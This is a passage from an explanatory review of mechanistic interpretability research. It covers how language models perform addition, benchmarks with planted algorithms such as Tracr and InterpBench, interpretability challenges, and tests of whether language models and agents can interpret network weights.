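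The researchers chose the types of rule by looking at the plots, then had a program assign neurons to those types. A neuron counted as following a rule if the overlap between the problems that most activated it and the rule's problems exceeded 0.6. By this standard, 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation followed at least one rule. The researchers acknowledge that people defined the categories and that the model's own abstractions may differ.

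Removing all the neurons for one type of rule lowered accuracy from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems that rule covered, and by less on other problems. This supports the idea that the neurons have specialised roles, but it doesn't rule out the helix. A neuron that contributes to a wave is also active on some sums and silent on others, so removing it would probably have a similar effect.

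The rules did not give a simple explanation for the model's mistakes. On average, problems the model got wrong matched more rule neurons than problems it got right, but the neurons gave slightly less support in total to the correct answer when the model was wrong.

### Rules and waves in the same neurons

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research into work that finds algorithms in language models and work that finds heuristics, and places the helix in the first group. Different models alone can't explain the disagreement, because both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

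But a rule such as "the sum ends in 5" repeats every ten numbers, so it is itself a periodic pattern. Kantamneni and Tegmark described the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons with waves and a straight line, and these descriptions preserved about 75% of the performance the neurons gave. The two paths in Haiku also resemble slow and fast waves. *Close enough?* (2026) recounts that Zhou and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar division in a version of GPT-2, where neuron blocks used slow waves to approximate the size of the answer and attention used fast ones for modular arithmetic. However, the Anthropic team also found features for numbers that start with particular digits, such as 95, which waves do not describe well.

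*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence, although ordinary sums were not its main subject. The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?". Language models represent the months as a circle, so the natural hypothesis was that the model adds modulo 12 by moving around that circle.

Using distributed alignment search, researchers found that the model combines the month and the number of months in layer 18, at the last token. They then swapped activations between different tasks. Activations from "6+8=" made the model answer a question about months with "February", and activations from "six months after August" made it answer ordinary sums with 14. The model had turned August into 8, added 6 to get 14, and then converted 14 into a month. Swaps between questions about months could not have shown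 that the intermediate result was 14 rather than 2, because both lead to February.

The second type of swap worked in just over 60% of cases, counting those in which the model answered 114 instead of 14. The circles put 14 and 114 in the same place, which explains that mistake. Swaps from questions about months that the model had failed, such as "twenty months after October", showed that in 63% of cases it had the correct sum, here 30, and had gone wrong only in converting it to a month.

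Feucht and colleagues then found 28 neurons responsible in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that block. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the others in the block left it at 86%. Many of these neurons seem to follow simple rules, such as responding to odd sums or to even ones. They also fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the combined output of each group points to the sum's position on the corresponding circle. When the researchers removed the neurons for odd and even sums, some of the probability moved to neighbouring answers.

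Rules describe what single neurons in this layer do, while waves describe what a group of them computes. Studying neurons one by one hid how they work together, as it did in the permutation networks.

The same neurons may provide the missing multiplication. Each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B computes two values from its input and multiplies them. In the calendar tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons computed one value from each of the two numbers being added. In ordinary addition, however, both values depended on both numbers, so it remains unclear how the model combines the numbers. The evidence also comes from only one model. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

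### Where and when the model adds

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, left aside which algorithm the model uses and asked where in the text and in which layers it does the work. They looked for the least computation with which Llama 3 8B could still add three numbers between 0 and 100. They restricted it in three stages, counting layers from 0:

1. Up to layer 14, no token receives information about the other numbers. The researchers replace each token's activations with their average over many problems that have the same token in the same place.
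2. In layers 15 and 16, the last token collects information from the others.
3. In the remaining layers, the last token works alone.

The restricted model, called *All-for-One*, still got 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right. Its accuracy was still 95.5% after the researchers removed 59 of the 64 attention heads in layers 15 and 16. Three of the important heads each attended to a different one of the three numbers.

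The full model may work differently from the restricted one, so Mamidanna and colleagues also tested the full model by stopping the last token from reading the others in one layer at a time. Doing this in layer 15 caused a large drop in performance on every task they tried, and layer 16 mattered for all but two. The restricted model's success also depended on the replacement used in the first stage. With four other ways of keeping the tokens apart, it got nothing right, and a researcher who had tried only those would have concluded that the numbers must interact early.

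All-for-One kept 85% of Llama 3 8B's correct answers on sums of two numbers, but less than 1% when the same kind of sum appeared in a story about cookies or in a line of Python. GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B needed seven or eight layers for the second stage and kept less than two thirds of their correct answers. Still, the result suggests that Llama doesn't add the first two numbers early on and store their sum at the second number, though the last token could still add the numbers in two steps.

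This account is compatible with both rules and waves, since either could operate at the last token. Other methods give very similar timing. Nikankin and colleagues could read the answer out of Llama 3 8B only at the last token and only from layer 16. In Llama 3.1 8B, Feucht and colleagues found that the number of months reached the last token at layer 15, three layers before the addition. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, swapped the last token's activations between three-digit sums, which never transferred the answer in early layers but always did from layer 17. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, have since used All-for-One to test whether AI agents can explain a circuit's parts.

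### Models that read one digit at a time

None of these accounts includes a carry, but that may depend on how the models read numbers. Nikankin's and Mamidanna's teams both warn that their results may not apply to models that split numbers into digits. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied such a model, Qwen3-4B, as it added three ten-digit numbers.

The model writes the answer from left to right, so for each digit it has to work out the carry from columns it has not yet reached. Take 123 + 392 + 136. The hundreds add up to 5, the tens to 14 and the units to 11. Wen and colleagues define a *carry potential* for the hundreds column:

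14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51

Rounding this down gives the carry, 1, so the first digit of the answer is 5 + 1 = 6. They propose that the model estimates the potential with some error and then converts it into a whole number. If so, the model should make most of its mistakes when the potential is close to a whole number. For example, an estimate of 1.01 for a true value of 0.99 would make the digit one too high. The model's errors matched this prediction.

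Plots of the activations also showed the potential increasing smoothly between one carry and the next. Like a probe's result, this pattern does not show that the model uses the carry. If the proposal is right, a search for the school method in Qwen would find its carry as a running estimate instead of a separate 0, 1 or 2.

Small networks trained only on arithmetic can come closer than large models to working column by column. Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found that a one-layer transformer processed the digits in parallel streams and used different algorithms for different positions. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small model that learned multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer and represented the incoming carry at that space. According to the paper, this does not contradict the results from large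 models, because the training data for large models never required them to learn a systematic carry.

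## What do models with a known, built-in algorithm show about these methods?

Researchers know which algorithm a planted model uses because they built it in themselves, so they can check an explanation of the model against it, which they can't do for the competing accounts of addition in language models.

### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to the parts of a transformer. Some instructions change the value at each position separately, as a block of neurons does. Others select positions and average the values there, as an attention head does. Lindner and colleagues use a three-line program as their main example. At each position, it works out what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

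```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The program marks every "x" with 1 and every other token with 0. For each position, it then selects that position and all earlier ones and averages their marks. If the input is x, a, c, x, the marks are 1, 0, 0, 1 and the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Tracr turns the program into weights in six steps:

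1. Draw a graph of the operations that shows which ones depend on which.
2. List every value each operation could produce. The list is finite because Tracr limits the vocabulary and the length of the input.
3. Translate each operation separately into a block of neurons or an attention head.
4. Assign these pieces to layers in an order that respects the dependencies.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable may use.
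6. Write out the weight matrices.

The finished model keeps 14 numbers at each position. Twelve describe the input, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. The first attention layer does nothing and is there only because a transformer has to start with one. The block of neurons after it writes a 1 into is_x wherever the token is "x". The next attention layer spreads its attention evenly over the current and earlier positions and writes the average of is_x into frac_prevs. The last block of neurons also does nothing.

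Attention can average but not count, so the sorting program counts smaller elements indirectly. The head attends equally to the positions of the smaller elements and to a marker at the start of the input. If there are w smaller elements, the marker receives 1/(1 + w) of the attention, and the next block of neurons calculates w from that share. For example, with two smaller elements, the marker receives 1/3 of the attention, so the count is 1 ÷ (1/3) − 1 = 2.

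Compiled models are much easier to read than trained ones. Anyone who looked at the right dimension would see is_x switch on at every "x". Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (*InterpBench*, 2024) point out that most of the weights and activations are zero and that no features are in superposition. A method could do well by exploiting these properties, so Lindner and colleagues treat success on compiled models as a minimum requirement.

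To make the models more realistic, the researchers also trained them to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction program worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed sorting model was also almost always right, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's (the average similarity was about 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). The original had a separate dimension for each place in the sorted list and switched on the one that matched a number's place. The compressed model seemed to record the place as the size of a single value. Training changed this part of the built-in design even though the researchers had penalised differences between the two models' layer outputs and kept all weights fixed except those used for compression.

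### Training a network to follow a program

InterpBench trains new networks to carry out the programs from compiled models. It builds on *interchange intervention training*, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2022). Researchers swap activations as in an ordinary test, but when the network's answer differs from the algorithm's prediction, they adjust the network's weights to reduce the difference.

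Geiger and colleagues demonstrate this with a network that should answer "true" only if both of its inputs are 1:

h1 = 0.45 x1 + 0.05 x2
h2 = 0.05 x1 + 0.50 x2

The network answers "true" when h1 + h2 is greater than 1, which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The researchers want h1 to hold the first input and h2 the second. Copying h1 from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1) should therefore produce "true", but 0.45 + 0.50 is 0.95, so the network answers "false". Six of the 32 swaps failed in this way. After a single training step on one of the failed swaps, all 32 passed.

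This training has a gap because it only swaps parts that have a role in the algorithm. In a variation on an example from Gupta and colleagues, suppose a network should compute 3x + 2. Component A is meant to hold 3x. Components B and C have no role, but each happens to hold x, and the network returns A + B − C + 2. On input 1, it correctly returns 5. Swapping in A from a run on input 2 gives 6 + 1 − 1 + 2 = 8, which matches the algorithm, so the network passes. But swapping in B from the same run gives 3 + 2 − 1 + 2 = 6, so B affects the output even though it should not be part of the circuit.

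Gupta and colleagues close this gap with *strict interchange intervention training*, which adds up three losses:

- The *interchange loss* penalises the network if swapping a part that has a role gives a different answer from the matching swap in the algorithm.
- The *strictness loss* penalises it if swapping a part with no role changes the right answer.
- The *behaviour loss* penalises wrong answers when nothing is swapped.

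They trained the main models until every swap of either kind gave the required answer on a separate set of inputs. The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while compiled models usually have one or two, so some heads in the new networks have no role.

InterpBench contains 86 of these networks. GPT-4 wrote the programs for 26 of them after seeing a few examples, and another 59 come from an existing collection called TracrBench. The last one follows a simplified version of the circuit that earlier researchers proposed for the task with names ("John gave a book to"). Gupta and colleagues evaluated this model and 16 of the others. Researchers have since also tested AI agents on the benchmark.

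Two comparisons suggest that these networks are more realistic than compiled models. In a network trained on the fraction program, the weights in one matrix were distributed much more like an ordinarily trained network's than like the compiled model's. Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC, an automated method that removes connections one by one and keeps those that matter, at many levels of strictness. They ablated everything it rejected and measured the remaining accuracy. In 11 randomly chosen tasks, these networks' accuracy followed that of ordinarily trained networks more closely than the compiled models' accuracy did.

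The comparison is with small networks trained on the same tasks, so it provides little evidence about how similar InterpBench is to a language model. The strictness loss makes researchers more certain about the circuit, but networks trained without it looked about as realistic.

Gupta and colleagues concede that even their built-in circuits may not be entirely correct. When they replaced the activations of parts outside the circuit with their averages, there was almost no effect. Setting the activations to zero showed that some of those parts mattered, and in one task zeroing a single outside part changed the output on every test input. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, however. The two results may differ because an outside part can add a constant to the output. If a part always adds 2, swapping in its activation from another run changes nothing, but setting it to zero changes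 the output.

InterpBench also cannot test every method. It is a poor test of sparse autoencoders because each network performs only one task and so has too few features to put in superposition. Gupta and colleagues leave tests of DAS, which searches for directions inside a layer, to future work because they assigned the algorithm's variables to whole heads and blocks of neurons.

### Testing the tests

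Researchers can use known circuits to compare the automated methods that search for circuits. An earlier study compared ACDC with *subnetwork probing*, which uses training to learn which parts of a model to keep, mostly on circuits worked out by hand. The two methods did about equally well, but nobody knew whether those circuits were right. Gupta and colleagues found that some heads in GPT-2 small outside the published circuit for the task with names affected the output more than some inside it.

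On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing. *Edge attribution patching*, which uses gradients to estimate the importance of connections, did poorly in its basic form, but a version that averages gradients over several steps was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC. This ranking may partly reflect how the researchers made the benchmark. The networks had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to 100%, which would disadvantage some gradient-based methods.

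With all these methods, researchers look for a *faithful* circuit, meaning one that reproduces the full network's output when they replace the signals from everything outside it. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, asked whether the circuit with the higher faithfulness score is the better of two circuits of equal size. They scored each circuit by how closely its answer probabilities matched the full network's. Then, on new prompts, they counted how often it gave the same answer as the full network (or, in one task, a valid answer). They called it a *misranking* when the circuit with the higher score did worse on the new prompts.

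The experiments covered ten InterpBench networks and, in pretrained language models, four tasks for which earlier researchers had published circuits. The table shows misrankings among circuits found by four automated methods, with replacement signals taken from other prompts. The loss is how much worse the preferred circuit did on the new prompts, in percentage points, averaged over the misranked pairs.

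| Method | Pretrained models: pairs misranked | Pretrained models: loss | InterpBench: pairs misranked | InterpBench: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 | 8.4% | 0.34 |
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.82 | 7.2% | 0.32 |
| The same with averaged gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 | 2.5% | 0.11 |
| Subnetwork probing of connections | 13.2% | 1.96 | 16.2% | 0.12 |

The losses in the table are small, so most of these mistakes are choices between circuits of similar quality. Geng and colleagues used 100 new prompts for each task, so in the pretrained models a loss of one percentage point is about one prompt, and some of the reversals could be due to chance. Two other common ways of calculating the score misranked circuits at similar rates in the pretrained models.

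Setting the outside signals to zero caused much larger losses. The researchers made altered copies of the known circuits by swapping some of their parts for outside ones. In a task where GPT-2 small has to complete a year with a later one, zeroing misranked 53.4% of the pairs of altered circuits, with an average loss of 25.5 points. In one InterpBench network, zeroing ranked an altered circuit above the planted one in 71.7% of comparisons, with an average loss of 61.3 points. Using signals from other prompts instead reduced these figures to 1.1% and 0.07 points. That milder replacement ranked an altered circuit above the planted one in at most 9.3% of comparisons in any of the ten networks.

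Geng and colleagues attribute these misrankings to *context distortion*. Replacing the signals outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the circuit's own parts, and a worse circuit may perform better on these unusual inputs. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs with a loss of at least half a point, all of which remained misranked on new prompts. They then restored some of the network's original outside signals without changing either circuit. This reversed 49 of the 50 misrankings in the pretrained models and 47 of the 50 in InterpBench. In 60 cases, restoring about a twentieth of the groups of outside connections was enough.

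The search could try up to 50 restorations for each pair. This is therefore good evidence that outside signals can determine which circuit looks better, but it does not provide a better score. Geng and colleagues note that restored signals may give a circuit information it would not compute by itself. They also judge circuits by their answers, which can be right even if the circuit does not recover the mechanism.

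Even a planted circuit needs some interpretation before researchers can check a method's results against it. InterpBench lists a circuit's components, but Geng and colleagues' test needed the connections between components. Copying them from one published graph gave 30 connections, but this left out part of what the components contributed. Reproducing the benchmark's own results took 587 connections.

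Planted models are less suitable for studying mistakes, because researchers train them until they make almost none. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits in pretrained models often reproduce the model's successes but not its failures. On the task with names, four circuits for GPT-2 small matched the model's choice on at least 97.3% of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. In a separate test, the published handmade circuit reproduced 14.2% of the model's errors. Adding selected outputs from omitted heads raised this to 75.1%, with almost no loss of correct answers.

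### Recovering a rule that someone else planted

Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher, complained that researchers usually picked tasks that suited their methods. In February 2023, Casper published two trained networks, kept the rules behind their training labels secret, and offered a charity donation for each solution. Benchmarks can also score a method without keeping anything secret from its user.

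One of these models sorted pictures of handwritten digits into two unnamed classes. Casper's hints included a picture of a 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn, in *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, started by inspecting the 200 neurons just before the output. They plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most, and the pictures formed a V, with class 0 at the corner and class 1 along both arms. They then generated images that strongly activated each neuron. Some looked like a 1 and others like its negative. The hint picture lay at the far end of one arm, and its negative lay along the other.

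They guessed that class 1 contained pictures very similar to the 1 or to its negative, and found a measure of similarity by trial and error. Multiply each pixel by the matching pixel of the hint picture minus 0.5, then add up the results. The resulting rule agreed with 96.2% of the network's labels. Casper, in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, revealed that the real rule used the total pixel difference from the hint picture. Small and large differences meant class 1, and medium ones class 0. The two rules are nearly the same, because if p is a pixel between 0 and 1 and t is a hint pixel that is either 0 or 1, then

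|p − t| = t − 2p(t − 0.5)

Adding this up over all the pixels gives a constant minus twice the similarity. The rules differ only where the hint picture is grey.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also intervened on the network by setting the neurons that detect the negative to zero. This unexpectedly put almost every picture in class 1, because those neurons lower the class 1 score when they detect nothing. Setting them to their lowest normal value instead reduced accuracy to chance on pictures like the negative and had little effect on pictures like the 1, as predicted. They also used *causal scrubbing*, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. Between 93% and 94% of the labels stayed the same.

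Inspection followed by testing succeeded here, though the hint made it easier. Casper later regretted giving the hint, because one person used it to find the rule without looking inside the network.

Casper's other network was a one-layer transformer that received two numbers from 0 to 112 and answered 0 or 1. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn describe their work on it in a second post with the same title. They examined attention patterns and tried swaps and neuron ablations before finding a pattern in the embeddings. After the attention layer, the activations varied along two directions that separated the classes, and the network answered 1 when the values along both were high enough. Causal scrubbing left 94% of the labels unchanged.

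But Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did not find Casper's rule, which added and subtracted points according to two curved boundaries, a sloping line and a remainder after division by 8, then checked whether the total was negative. They argued that nobody could recover this rule from the weights, because the network had mostly memorised its training examples in compressed form and interpolated between them. Casper declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk", and took the result as evidence against the idea that networks generally learn neat programs.

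*Thoughts about the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenge #2 (EIS VII #2)*, a later post, disagrees. It arranges the number pairs in a grid, where the correct label changes at most twice along each row, and argues that the network learns each row's pattern and roughly where the changes come. With everything else removed, four of the 1,024 hidden neurons reproduced 98.7% of the network's answers. The post also challenges Heimersheim and Hobbhahn's view that attention contributed little but noise. Fixing all eight attention heads at their average patterns preserved 92.9% of the answers, while fixing all but two preserved 98.9%.

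This post's analysis began with knowledge of Casper's rule. Its plots include the rule's boundaries, and its four neurons were chosen deliberately. According to the post, the mechanism had not been validated independently. Knowing the rule does not settle the dispute, because Casper specified only the labels, and training determined how the network produced them. In a compiled network, researchers could check the program to see which account was right.

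The trading firm Jane Street did build its algorithm into the weights. Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?* follows a student called Alex through a puzzle that the company had published. The network returned 0 for almost every input. Its weights were all whole numbers, so Alex could tell that someone had designed it by hand. Inspection quickly explained the end of the network, which compared 16 numbers v with 16 stored numbers x using

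max(0, v − x − 1) − 2 max(0, v − x) + max(0, v − x + 1)

This equals 1 if v and x are the same whole number and 0 otherwise. The network gave a positive output only if all 16 matched.

The rest was much harder. Alex spent days simplifying the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000, but automatic solvers still could not find an input that worked. Alex then considered what function a puzzle designer would have chosen. It had to be hard to run backwards, like a *hash function*, which scrambles a text into a fixed-length code. The pattern of layer widths also repeated 32 times, and ChatGPT confirmed that common hash functions work in blocks of this kind. Alex ran several hash functions on test inputs and compared their results with the network's activations, and only MD5 matched.

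Knowing which algorithm the network used made the rest of the inspection much easier. Alex matched groups of neurons to the variables in MD5 and found that the network went wrong on inputs longer than 32 characters because it stored their length incorrectly. The designers had not known about this bug. The answer was two English words whose hash matched the stored numbers, and Alex found them by trying words from a large list.

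Other puzzles are less demanding. Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* offered small trained networks in 2026, including one that counts the distinct symbols in a list. An earlier set by Alejandro Acelas scored solutions automatically by how well they matched hidden test data.

### Why a hidden answer is still a familiar one

Alex could guess MD5 because a person had chosen it from a short list of well-known functions. All planted algorithms have this weakness to some extent. They show whether a method can recover a kind of answer somebody has already thought of, but not whether it can find one nobody has imagined. A designer who planted an algorithm for modular addition before anyone had found the Fourier method would probably have used ordinary addition and subtracted the modulus when needed. A method could have recovered that algorithm perfectly and still been unable to recognise one that uses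 waves.

RASP narrows the choice further. Its programs either select a position or ignore it, and they cannot represent a circuit that only makes some words a little more likely, though circuits in language models often work this way. Having a language model write the programs adds variety but does not remove these limits.

The designer of a planted model can hide the answer from investigators, which helps a great deal. Investigators then cannot stop searching as soon as they see the expected answer, or choose a task because it suits their method. But a hidden answer can still be a familiar one, so they can guess what a designer would choose. Casper's point system was much harder to guess, but training apparently did not reproduce it.

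Models with a built-in algorithm have occasionally contained something nobody intended, such as the new encoding in the compressed sorting model and the bug in Jane Street's network. Researchers found both by comparing the network with an algorithm they already knew. In both cases, the known algorithm was still the right kind of description, and the network departed from it only slightly.

No published trial seems to have had one group inspect weights and another test hypotheses on the same hidden algorithms. The solvers' own accounts are a poor substitute. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn spent about 24 working hours on each of Casper's challenges, but say that their write-ups leave out the wrong turns. Several other people told Casper that they had got stuck, and nobody has compared how they worked. A fair trial would give both groups the same time and networks, and would include some algorithms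 that neither group was likely to think of beforehand.

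## Can AI systems read weights or propose hypotheses without human assumptions?

Both inspection and hypothesis testing depend on what a researcher thinks to look for. A language model can go through far more numbers than a person can, and it might suggest explanations that people would miss. Several teams have therefore asked language models to do the interpreting. They mostly used networks whose task or structure they already knew, so they could check whether the language model had read something from the network or guessed it.

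### Weights as text

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, gave the weights of trained networks to GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, and asked what the networks did. Astra also repaired networks and wrote new ones, but these were its results on reading:

| Networks | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Four that play simple video games | Which game? | Right for all four |
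| Three that generate images | Which shape? | Right for all three, but it drew outlines and the networks draw filled shapes |
| Three small language models without their first and last layers | Which language, and which attention heads copy earlier text? | Right language in six of six attempts, and exactly the right heads in all three |
| Pairs of versions of Gemma 3 270M | Which one agrees with whatever the user suggests? | Wrong in all four attempts |

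Astra picked the right model in all three Gemma pairs once it could see attention patterns on texts it had written. Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that guessing would get all three right one time in eight. Honnibal (2026) adds in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post* that Astra worked from the raw numbers alone only on the small game and image networks. For the language models, it wrote Python code to analyse the weights.

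The game networks were easier to read than one might expect from their roughly 17,000 weights. The games took place on a grid, and the prompt labelled the input channels with names such as "agent" and "moving objects". Goedecke (2026), in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, plotted the size of the first-layer weights at each grid position. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen, the largest "agent" weights lay along the bottom row. Goedecke thinks a person could name at least three of the four games from these plots.

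Still, Astra must have used the weights, because they were the only difference between the four prompts, as Willison (2026) checked in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. Willison also gave three of the prompts to a much smaller open model, which named all three games.

### Copying heads and a default answer

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments on new networks with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. Kundu set the grading rules in advance and included ten untrained networks, all of which Claude recognised as untrained.

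Claude did best at finding *copying heads*, also called induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If a text mentions "Ann Lee" and later "Ann", a copying head makes "Lee" a more likely prediction for the next token. It depends on an attention head in an earlier layer, which records at each position which token came just before. The position of "Lee" therefore records that it follows "Ann". At the second "Ann", the copying head attends to the position with that record and copies its token.

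A researcher can look for such a pair without running the network. Multiplying a head's query and key matrices shows what it attends to, and multiplying its value and output matrices shows what it writes. If the later head attends to what the earlier head writes, the two probably work together. Claude did these calculations in every run, although the prompt didn't suggest them. Researchers had published the method in 2021, so Claude probably learned it in training. Claude could not have known the answers, because Kundu had trained the networks for this study.

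The three networks were trained on Python code, English, and *romaji* (Japanese written in Latin letters). Kundu removed the layers that link the networks to characters, then used the complete networks to measure which of their 24 heads copied repeated text. Each network had one clear copying head, which Claude named in all 15 runs. Claude also named some weaker heads, but every head it named scored higher than every head it left out.

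An assumption in the method caused a mistake. Claude concluded that heads that attend to the previous token must be in the first layer, so it never found the strongest one in the Python network, which was in the third layer.

When Kundu asked which language the networks had learned, Claude answered "English" in all 15 runs, with a confidence of 30% to 40%. It had found some relevant evidence, estimating that the Python network distinguished about 75 to 100 characters and the other two only 26 to 38. Claude considered source code for the Python network but rejected it, a mistake in weighing evidence. It never considered romaji for any network, which was a framing error.

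Kundu's game networks gave a similar result. They received 128 bytes of an Atari console's memory instead of a labelled grid. Claude identified Pong and Freeway in five of five attempts and Breakout in four of five, but never Ms. Pac-Man. In each case it could tell which bytes mattered from their unusually large weights, but it relied on memory for what they meant. For Pong and Breakout, it recalled published lists of what each byte stores and matched the bytes to them. For Ms. Pac-Man, it recalled no list that fitted and most often guessed Breakout.

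Claude did better than Astra at finding the model that agrees with the user, choosing correctly from the weights alone in all six runs. The runs were not independent, because they covered only three pairs of models and both attempts on a pair named the same attention head. Kundu had also trained the agreeable models to copy answer labels such as "B", which made the difference unusually visible in the weights. None of the heads that Claude named from the weights passed Kundu's test of whether they attended much more to the user's suggestion. When Claude could also see attention patterns, all six of its choices passed. The test is less informative about the heads Claude named from the weights, because Claude had claimed that those heads copied labels, and attention patterns cannot confirm copying.

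### Permuting the labels

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested more directly whether Claude Opus 5.5 reads meaning from weights or recalls it from memory. The main test used CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and outputs 2 to 7 for animals. Claude received about 125,000 weights as text, with no class names and no tools. It recognised the dataset, and when Ahmed asked what each output meant, it named all ten classes correctly.

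Claude could have done this in two ways. It could have traced the network's features from the pixels to each output to work out what that output detects. Or it could have noticed that the output weights form a group of four and a group of six, recognised CIFAR-10, and recalled the order of its classes. Both methods give the same ten names, so the correct answer doesn't show which one Claude used.

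To test whether Claude followed features or relied on the remembered order of the labels, Ahmed renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. Renumbering only moves each output's weights to a new place in the list, so the network computes the same scores and is just as accurate. Claude should find the vehicles at their new numbers if it followed features, but should give each number the name it had before if it relied on the remembered order.

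| Output | Class in the usual order | Class after renumbering |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Bird | Airplane |
| 4 | Deer | Automobile |
| 5 | Dog | Ship |
| 7 | Horse | Truck |

Claude found the group 2, 4, 5 and 7, so it had read the output weights. But it said the groups matched the standard order, described the automobile, ship and truck outputs as four-legged animals, and was wrong about all nine pairs of classes it interpreted. It also noticed that "cat" and "dog" were oddly opposed, but it counted this as evidence against CIFAR-10 and did not consider that someone might have reordered the labels.

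Like a well-chosen swap, this test works because the rival explanations predict different answers. Kundu also permuted networks, but shuffled their hidden neurons and left the inputs and outputs in place, so a model that relies on memorized input or output positions can pass Kundu's test.

Ahmed ran the label permutation only once. Working through 125,000 weights without a calculator may also be impossible for any reader, so the result does not show that Claude could never trace features. In several other sessions, Claude reported reading the first and last layers closely and only sampling the middle.

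Claude made the same kind of mistake with a network trained on satellite images, which distinguished six types of land cover with 99.57% accuracy. Claude found a feature that responds to dark green and correctly linked it to output 4, which stands for trees. But it mistook the dataset for CIFAR-10 and called the output "frog".

Claude was much better at local calculations. One set of numbers in these networks starts at 1. Each training step keeps nine tenths of the old value and adds a small amount from the data, so after three steps 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 of the starting value remains. Claude saw values near 0.729 and worked out that Ahmed had stopped training after about three steps. Even this calculation relied on knowing the default settings of a popular software library.

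### Agents that test their own hypotheses

Instead of only reading weights, a language model can run experiments. Khan and colleagues built an agent called HYVE (for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain") that receives a circuit and explains what each component does:

1. It writes and runs code to observe the component's activations or attention.
2. It proposes a hypothesis about the component's role.
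3. It designs and runs an intervention, then decides whether the result supports the hypothesis.
4. If not, it proposes another hypothesis, up to three in total.
5. Once it has dealt with every component, it gives each one a role from a list of five and describes the whole task.

HYVE is not given the list of roles until the last step, so the list can't limit its hypotheses. The roles are detecting a property, summarising several positions, moving content between positions, transforming a value and combining signals.

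Khan and colleagues tested HYVE on AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 InterpBench networks with 163 labelled components. These networks were trained to follow known programs, so the researchers could trace each component to a variable in its network's program and write the correct explanation. They ran HYVE with four language models.

| Language model | Right role | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Right task | Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | Code that ran |
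|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 1.24 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 0.71 | 62% |

The best role score (79%) and the best task score (83%) come from different models. The role score is also less impressive than it looks, because 72 of the 163 components transform a value, so answering "transforms a value" every time would score 44%.

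HYVE succeeded on the program that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It found that a block of neurons produced very different activations for "x" than for other tokens, and hypothesized that the block detects "x". It then swapped activations between the two kinds of token, and the output changed almost exactly as if the token itself had changed.

The agents failed mostly at validation. For the three closed models, people who checked 17 components found that nearly every hypothesis followed from the agent's observations. But the agents often planned tests that missed part of the hypothesis, or wrote code that crashed. In one case, a block of neurons recognised spam words one at a time. The agent proposed that the block combined information from earlier words, and planned to ablate a neuron and see whether performance fell. Performance could fall whether or not the block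 combined words, so the test could not have exposed the mistake.

HYVE also stops at the first hypothesis that a test supports. Its procedure doesn't require it to propose a rival hypothesis and find an intervention for which the two predict different results, so it has the same weakness as a researcher who accepts the first high swapping score.

A correct description of the task is weak evidence that HYVE understood the network, because HYVE also receives example inputs and outputs. It is instructed to trust the examples if they conflict with the mechanism it has found. Khan and colleagues compared HYVE with Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the tasks. Both described 76.7% of them correctly, but Claude Code intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the network.

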